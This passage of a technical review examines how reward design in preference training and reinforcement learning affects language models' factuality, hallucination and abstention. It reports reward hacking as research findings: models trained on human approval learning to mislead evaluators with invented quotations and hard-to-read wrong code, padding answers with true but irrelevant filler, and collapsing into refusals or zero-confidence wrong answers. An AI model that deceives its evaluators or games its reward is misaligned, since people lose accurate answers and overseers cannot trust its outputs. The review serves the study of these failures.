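| Reward model | 69.7% (0.58) | 62.3% (0.38) |
| Another labeler | 70.8% (0.61) | 60.4% (0.32) |

By the earlier formula, choosing the best of 16 summaries by ROUGE would have improved quality by 0.38 standard deviations before the training and not at all after it. Labelers also agreed less about the summaries produced after the training, so these were probably harder to tell apart. But the reward model still did better than chance on them, while ROUGE did not.

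The reward model also failed when training went far enough. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is the reward, π the probability that the policy gives to a response and π₀ the probability that the starting model gives to it, training maximises the average of

$$r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an early version of their reward model, each with a different value of the KL penalty coefficient β. Labelers liked the summaries better after a little optimisation and worse after a lot. At the highest level of optimisation, the reward model's predictions correlated negatively with the labelers' preferences.

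The KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀), measures how far a policy has moved. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.2 when n = 512. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached 14.0. To match that, best-of-n selection would need to generate more than three million summaries per post. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model much further from the texts on which its reward model was trained. But distance alone does not make summaries worse. At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

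### Wrong answers that convince people

Anyone can see that the ROUGE-trained summaries are flawed, but training on human approval can produce errors that are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured correctness and approval before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs.

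For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study.

For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 problems without knowing which model had written them. The 35 people who evaluated answers had three minutes for each judgment, and the 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

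| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. If it had not changed at all, these figures would show where the extra approval went. Let A be the change in the approval rate and E the change in the evaluators' error rate. Outputs that are wrong but approved then grow as a share of all outputs by (A + E)/2, and outputs that are right and approved grow by (A − E)/2. For the programs this gives 14.4 points and about zero, and for the public votes 8.4 and 1.0. With the reward based on judgements of arguments, approved wrong answers rise by 10.8 points and approved right ones fall by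 4.8. **On this estimate, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs.**

The evaluators' comments help explain this. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or made up irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. One response about open-access journals included invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

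A control experiment suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards.

The evaluators had little chance to check the answers thoroughly, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which few people can read in three minutes. More time would probably have reduced their errors, though people who vote on chatbots may spend even less time. The models were also small and are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

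### Hallucination before and after preference training

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. If c is the chosen response and d the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_0(d)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward, so training directly transfers any preference in the labels for fluent but false responses to the policy.

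*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO frequently makes models less factual. The hallucination rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2 7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma 2 2B. The paper attributes the increase to preference labels that reward fluency and confidence regardless of truth. That explanation fits the evidence on human raters, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other effects of the training.

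Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pairs of models on about 22,000 factual questions. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the version its developer released for chat. They also measured internal confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its answer. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show how many of the answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

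| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The chat models were less accurate in every pair and made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, because the base models saw a few worked examples first while the chat models received the question in their usual chat format. A chat model may also repeat part of the question in its answer, which raises the average probability because those words are predictable. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the chat models the same prompts as the base models, those three still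 made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in several stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The comparison of finished models doesn't show which stage caused the damage. Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through its training. They report that fine-tuning made it less uncertain and that preference training then widened the gap between its top answer and the alternatives, including when that answer was wrong.

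### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models also learn from verifiable rewards, typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. One common method, GRPO, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, training pushes its probability up or down in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

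Suppose a policy can't reliably answer a question and generates eight responses: one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. After normalization, the lucky guess gets +2.65, while the wrong guesses and the "I don't know" each get −0.38. Training therefore makes abstaining less likely, as ordinary exam scoring does. Training also reinforces any false statements in the lucky guess's reasoning with the same +2.65, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

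*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools with a GRPO-style method and tested it every 100 steps. The reward rose steadily, but so did the rate of hallucination on tasks where no tool was available or only irrelevant ones were. The model had apparently learned to call a tool whether or not a suitable one existed. The result is for one small model and one kind of error.

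Evidence on reasoning models in general is mixed. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning significantly increased hallucination. They attribute this to noisy training updates, randomness in what the model writes, and the risk of settling on a poor strategy that happens to earn some reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also cites evaluations in which reasoning models tended to hallucinate more than other models, though the two groups can differ in other ways besides training method.

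*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Yao and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng often found an increase even when fine-tuning came first, so the order of training can't fully explain the results.

### When preference training improves accuracy

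Stiennon and colleagues found that policies trained on human feedback wrote more accurate summaries than policies trained only to imitate human summaries. Labelers rated accuracy on a seven-point scale. Coverage of the important points improved more than accuracy did.

Labelers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues had unusually good conditions for noticing errors. They could see the original post, and the human summaries used for training were only 24 to 48 tokens long. Their instructions listed accuracy among the main criteria, and the researchers trained them, answered their questions and monitored their work. As a result, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The reward model also learned to respond to facts. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time.

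Even these labelers sometimes put coverage ahead of accuracy. In one comparison, chosen because it was difficult, the post described a bride's anxiety about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, and the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

Stiennon and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons of summaries from newer policies and retraining the reward model on all of them. This should help when the correlation changes during training, because the reward model learns from the kinds of text the policy now writes. Retraining can't help with errors that the labelers overlook.

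DPO can also reduce hallucination when preference pairs are chosen by the difference in accuracy between their responses. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had Qwen3 8B write eight responses to each prompt and used a program to check their claims against web pages. They paired the two responses that differed most in accuracy, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%, so the model couldn't just learn to write longer or shorter answers. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 66.9%, according to the paper's introduction, but its results section gives the starting rate as 61.9%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

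*DA-DPO* (2026) found that preference training reduced hallucination in models that answer questions about images, but made them worse at general tasks. It proposes adjusting the training to the difficulty of each preference pair. On most benchmarks, models trained this way lost less general ability than those trained with ordinary DPO.

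## Rewards that check claims or pay for abstaining

Training on preference pairs chosen for accuracy reduces hallucination only modestly, partly because the policy learns from responses collected before training began. Reinforcement learning can instead check responses that the policy generates during training, and reward it for making supported claims or for saying that it doesn't know.

### Entailment as the reward

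Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this for summaries, with a reward based on whether the source entails the summary. In its simplest form, such a reward is

$$r = P(\text{source entails summary})$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It uses no reference, so a summary gains nothing by repeating an unsupported claim from one, as it can with ROUGE.

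The formula also contains nothing about whether the summary is useful. Roit and colleagues warn that better consistency may come at the cost of less informative or more extractive summaries, meaning ones that copy more from the source. A simple calculation explains the first cost. If each claim in a summary has an independent 95% chance of being supported, the chance that the source supports all n claims is

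$$0.95^n$$

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 95% for one claim, 77% for five and 60% for ten. A policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving claims out, without making the remaining ones more accurate. Copying from the source also raises the reward, because a source always entails its own sentences.

### Counting supported claims

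For longer answers, the reward can count supported claims, as FActScore does. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe five methods for making models more factual, including one called FactGRPO. If a response contains T claims and S of them have support, its reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1\log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J$$

J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the response to a reference response, and 0 otherwise. In the released settings, λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 0.1, so nearly all of the reward comes from the first term.

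Suppose the policy adds one more claim, which has a probability q of being supported. The expected value of the first term rises if

$$q > \frac{S}{1+T}$$

This resembles the guessing formula for ROUGE-1, and it also ignores whether the addition is relevant. Amatya and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies, which averaged 27.6 claims, 12.0 of them supported. A response with those averages gets 0.42 from the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.57, slightly more than the 0.56 it would get from correcting four of the false ones.

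One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, but then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The response earned 0.93 from the first term and nothing for relevance. A plain "I don't know" makes no claims, so it would earn at most the 0.1 for relevance.

Amatya and colleagues call such additions filler claims and found them in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies. However, the other methods that produced long answers had rates of up to 46%, so FactGRPO training doesn't appear to have increased filler. The training run was also only a tenth as long as the published one, and its average reward hardly rose.

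*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* provides better evidence of exploitation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a similar reward called VeriScore, and the model learned to add true but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with trivially true general statements. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers for overall quality, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2.

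### One bit for the whole response

Chen and colleagues' own method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, gives no partial credit. Before training, a web search collects up to ten pages for each prompt. During training, a program selects the eight passages most relevant to the policy's response, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, looks for contradictions between the passages and the response as a whole:

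$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen3 8B. The first two columns are each averages over two datasets.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
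| Reward from an LLM judge of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The two starting rates given earlier for DPO differ because 76.2%, which fell to 66.9%, was for biographies alone, while 61.9% is the average for both kinds of long answer.

The binary reward shortened the biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims the policy dropped were unsupported.

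On short-answer tasks, the improvement came from abstaining. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Chen and colleagues describe these as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those are percentage-point drops, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

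A single bit is harder to exploit because filler can't change it. If a response contains a contradiction, no number of true statements will raise its reward above 0, and if it contains none, it already has the maximum. Chen and colleagues also tried three intermediate designs:

- Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5 left it sensitive to style.
- Rewarding the share of claims that no passage contradicted led the policy to write true but less relevant statements.
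- Having the same checker rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

All three lowered answer quality, so the protection seems to depend on judging the response as a whole and giving no partial credit.

The binary reward still favours short answers. If a new claim has a probability q of escaping contradiction, adding it multiplies the expected reward by q, so adding a claim can never raise the expected reward. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages the policy from shortening its answers. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty's coefficient to 0.001 in one comparison, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. The right value probably depends on the model, because the 8-billion-parameter model in the table was trained with 0.001. They also stopped training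 if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may have helped preserve the AlpacaEval score.

### Penalising wrong answers

If training questions have known answers, the reward can put the exam with a penalty for wrong answers directly into practice. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this Reinforced Hesitation:

$$r = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{right answer}\\ 0 & \text{"I don't know"}\\ -\lambda & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

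They first tested whether telling a model about the penalty is enough. They gave 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, school maths problems and other questions, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% incorrectly. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

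Training worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles incorrectly. With λ = 1, that share fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one stage of training, but this later fell to 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, because answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model was more than 95% sure. The training method, a variant of GRPO, may also explain why the model never started answering again. If all the responses to a prompt say "I don't know", they get the same reward, so they give the model no training signal.

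Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition maths problems. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, give each model's score on 100 questions under two penalties.

| Trained with | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 77 | −25 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.15% | 81 | 25 |
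| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Training with λ = 1 lowers right answers by one point and wrong answers by about five. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers wrong answers by another 3.5 points, but it also lowers right answers by nearly 25. The increase in λ is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Passing declined questions from a cautious model to a less cautious one can recover some of the lost answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues did this, the models together got 90.0% of the maths problems right, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

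### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can also answer and state how confident it is, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Many of these use the Brier score, the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

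If the Brier score is the whole reward, a right answer gets −(1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². A model that has a probability p of being right, and honestly states c = p, can expect

$$-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2 = -p(1-p)$$

For a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right, this is −0.25. But if the model deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest reward available, so it can be perfectly calibrated while giving useless answers.

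Adding one point for a right answer fixes this if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows the share of right answers by difficulty.

| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, minus the Brier score | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
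| The same, minus twice the Brier score | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the second row, the expected reward always rises with the chance of being right, so the model keeps trying and accuracy hardly changes. In the third row, the expected reward is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up with zero confidence. As this predicts, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on the hard questions (54%) than on the medium (45%) or easy ones (16%). With this faulty kind of reward, the model sometimes just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the double penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one collection of maths problems but fell to almost zero on another.

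Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combine a Brier penalty with a reward for abstaining that varies from question to question. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{answer}} = 2y-1-0.5\,(c-y)^2 \qquad r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2q-1)$$

where q is the estimated probability that the model gets this question right less than half the time when it answers. The program estimates q from the other responses to the same question. If six of them attempt an answer and one is right, q is 0.94 and abstaining earns 0.44. If five of the six are right, abstaining costs 0.44.

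The training reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average. Zhang and colleagues compared it with TruthRL, a method with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. For a version of Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, their measure of truthfulness was 80.6% with TruthRL and 87.9% with their method. But this measure counts an abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100%. Their other measures imply that abstentions rose from 47% to 61%, while right answers fell from 33.7% to 26.5% and wrong ones from 19.4% to 12.1%. The model lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. The method did better with Qwen2.5 7B, raising the average margin of right answers over wrong ones from 15.4 to 20.9 points.

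The table makes the same comparison for all of these methods. The last column shows what the ratio would have been if the model had chosen its extra abstentions at random. Both columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Change | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, PopQA | 18 | 3.5 |
| Binary reward, GPQA | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, maths, λ from 0 to 1 | 5 | 0.13 |
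| Reinforced Hesitation, maths, λ from 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| CalibraRL instead of TruthRL, Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The abstentions were better than random in every case, so these models had learned something about which questions they would get wrong. But as a model abstains more often, each further abstention is more likely to give up a correct answer, because it mostly gets the remaining questions right.

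### Five methods under a fair comparison

Most of these results come from the people who invented the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five methods for improving factuality. They first repeated each one in its original setting as closely as they could.

| Method | What it rewards | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
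| FLAME | Share of supported claims, used to choose DPO pairs | Biographies 2.6 points more factual than with ordinary DPO (published: 5.6), but less helpful answers than published |
| FactAlign | Responses and sentences with well-supported claims | Released model improved by 2.7 points; a retrained one, without part of the original data, got 2.6 points worse |
| KnowRL | +2 for right, +1 for refusing, −1 for wrong, plus format and supported claims | Four of the first five runs collapsed into refusals |
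| FactGRPO | The formula with S and T above | 1.1 and 2.8 points more precise after a tenth of the training (published: 21.2 and 19.5) |
| FAITH | +2 to −2, depending on whether the model seems to know the answer | 0.3 points more precise (published, without its search stage: 1.2) |

KnowRL's refusals follow from its reward. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns 3p − 1 on average and refusing earns 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above two thirds. The run that didn't collapse used the paper's learning rate and began with the round of supervised training the paper recommends.

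The KnowRL model that its developers released does refuse, however. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The published measure leaves refusals out and gives accuracy on the rest, which rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. **The score nearly tripled, while the number of right answers fell from nine to two.**

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The biography columns count only claims relevant to the prompt. F1@20 combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 20.

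| Method | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, precision | Biographies, F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
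| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model in this comparison were statistically significant. One is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies, which disappears with a slightly different target number of claims. The other is FAITH's high precision on biographies, which it achieved with answers about three words long.

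The SimpleQA columns also show that a summary score can be misleading. The study combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones by taking their harmonic mean. FactGRPO has the highest combined score, 0.066 compared with 0.057 for the untrained model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. Their best evidence comes from scoring every model's responses with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the untrained model's responses than to those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's responses far higher than the others, but only because all the others lacked the required format and automatically got −1. On prompts that called for long answers, two of the three parts of KnowRL's reward gave no useful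 signal. One part checks for tags that the model never wrote, and the other looks up Wikipedia articles by title, which a question doesn't supply.

The rewards didn't cause the largest changes, though. Most of these methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after that stage. By then, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6%, and FAITH's biographies had shrunk from 274 words to 3. The reward-based stage that followed made little difference to any of the methods.

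The negative result calls for caution mainly because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, with small add-on layers instead of the whole model, and often for less time than in the original papers. Longer training might reveal more of these rewards' benefits or faults. The study also didn't include Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward or Reinforced Hesitation.

### Which old failures return

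Rewards that count claims have the same problem as averages, because true padding makes up for false claims. Repeated claims can also serve as padding. In one biography, VeriScore twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader, because it had extracted two nearly identical claims. These rewards are also sensitive to wording, since VeriScore often splits the same text differently. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

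These rewards also depend on the evidence used to check claims. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, a larger change than any of the training methods produced. In a sample that two people checked by hand, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on it would therefore lose reward for many true claims, particularly those about obscure subjects.

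The binary reward avoids this by penalising only contradictions, but it therefore doesn't penalise an invented detail if no retrieved page mentions the subject. So far there is little sign that policies exploit this gap much. In their tests of long answers, Chen and colleagues counted unsupported claims as false even if nothing contradicted them, and the rate of false claims still fell.

These rewards largely fix two older failures. They don't give a summariser credit for repeating a reference's unsupported claims, and those that score an abstention above a wrong answer remove the incentive to guess even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. But if the penalty for a wrong answer is too high, the model refuses questions it could have answered.

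The binary reward should also be more sensitive to a single error. When Chen and colleagues corrected the one false statement in a response, an LLM judge of overall quality raised its score by only 0.1. If the checker makes no mistakes, the same correction should raise the binary reward from 0 to 1, and a harmless rewording should leave it unchanged. But correcting only one of two errors leaves the reward at 0. If every response to a prompt contains at least one error, all of them get 0, and the policy can't learn from that prompt that some were more accurate than others.
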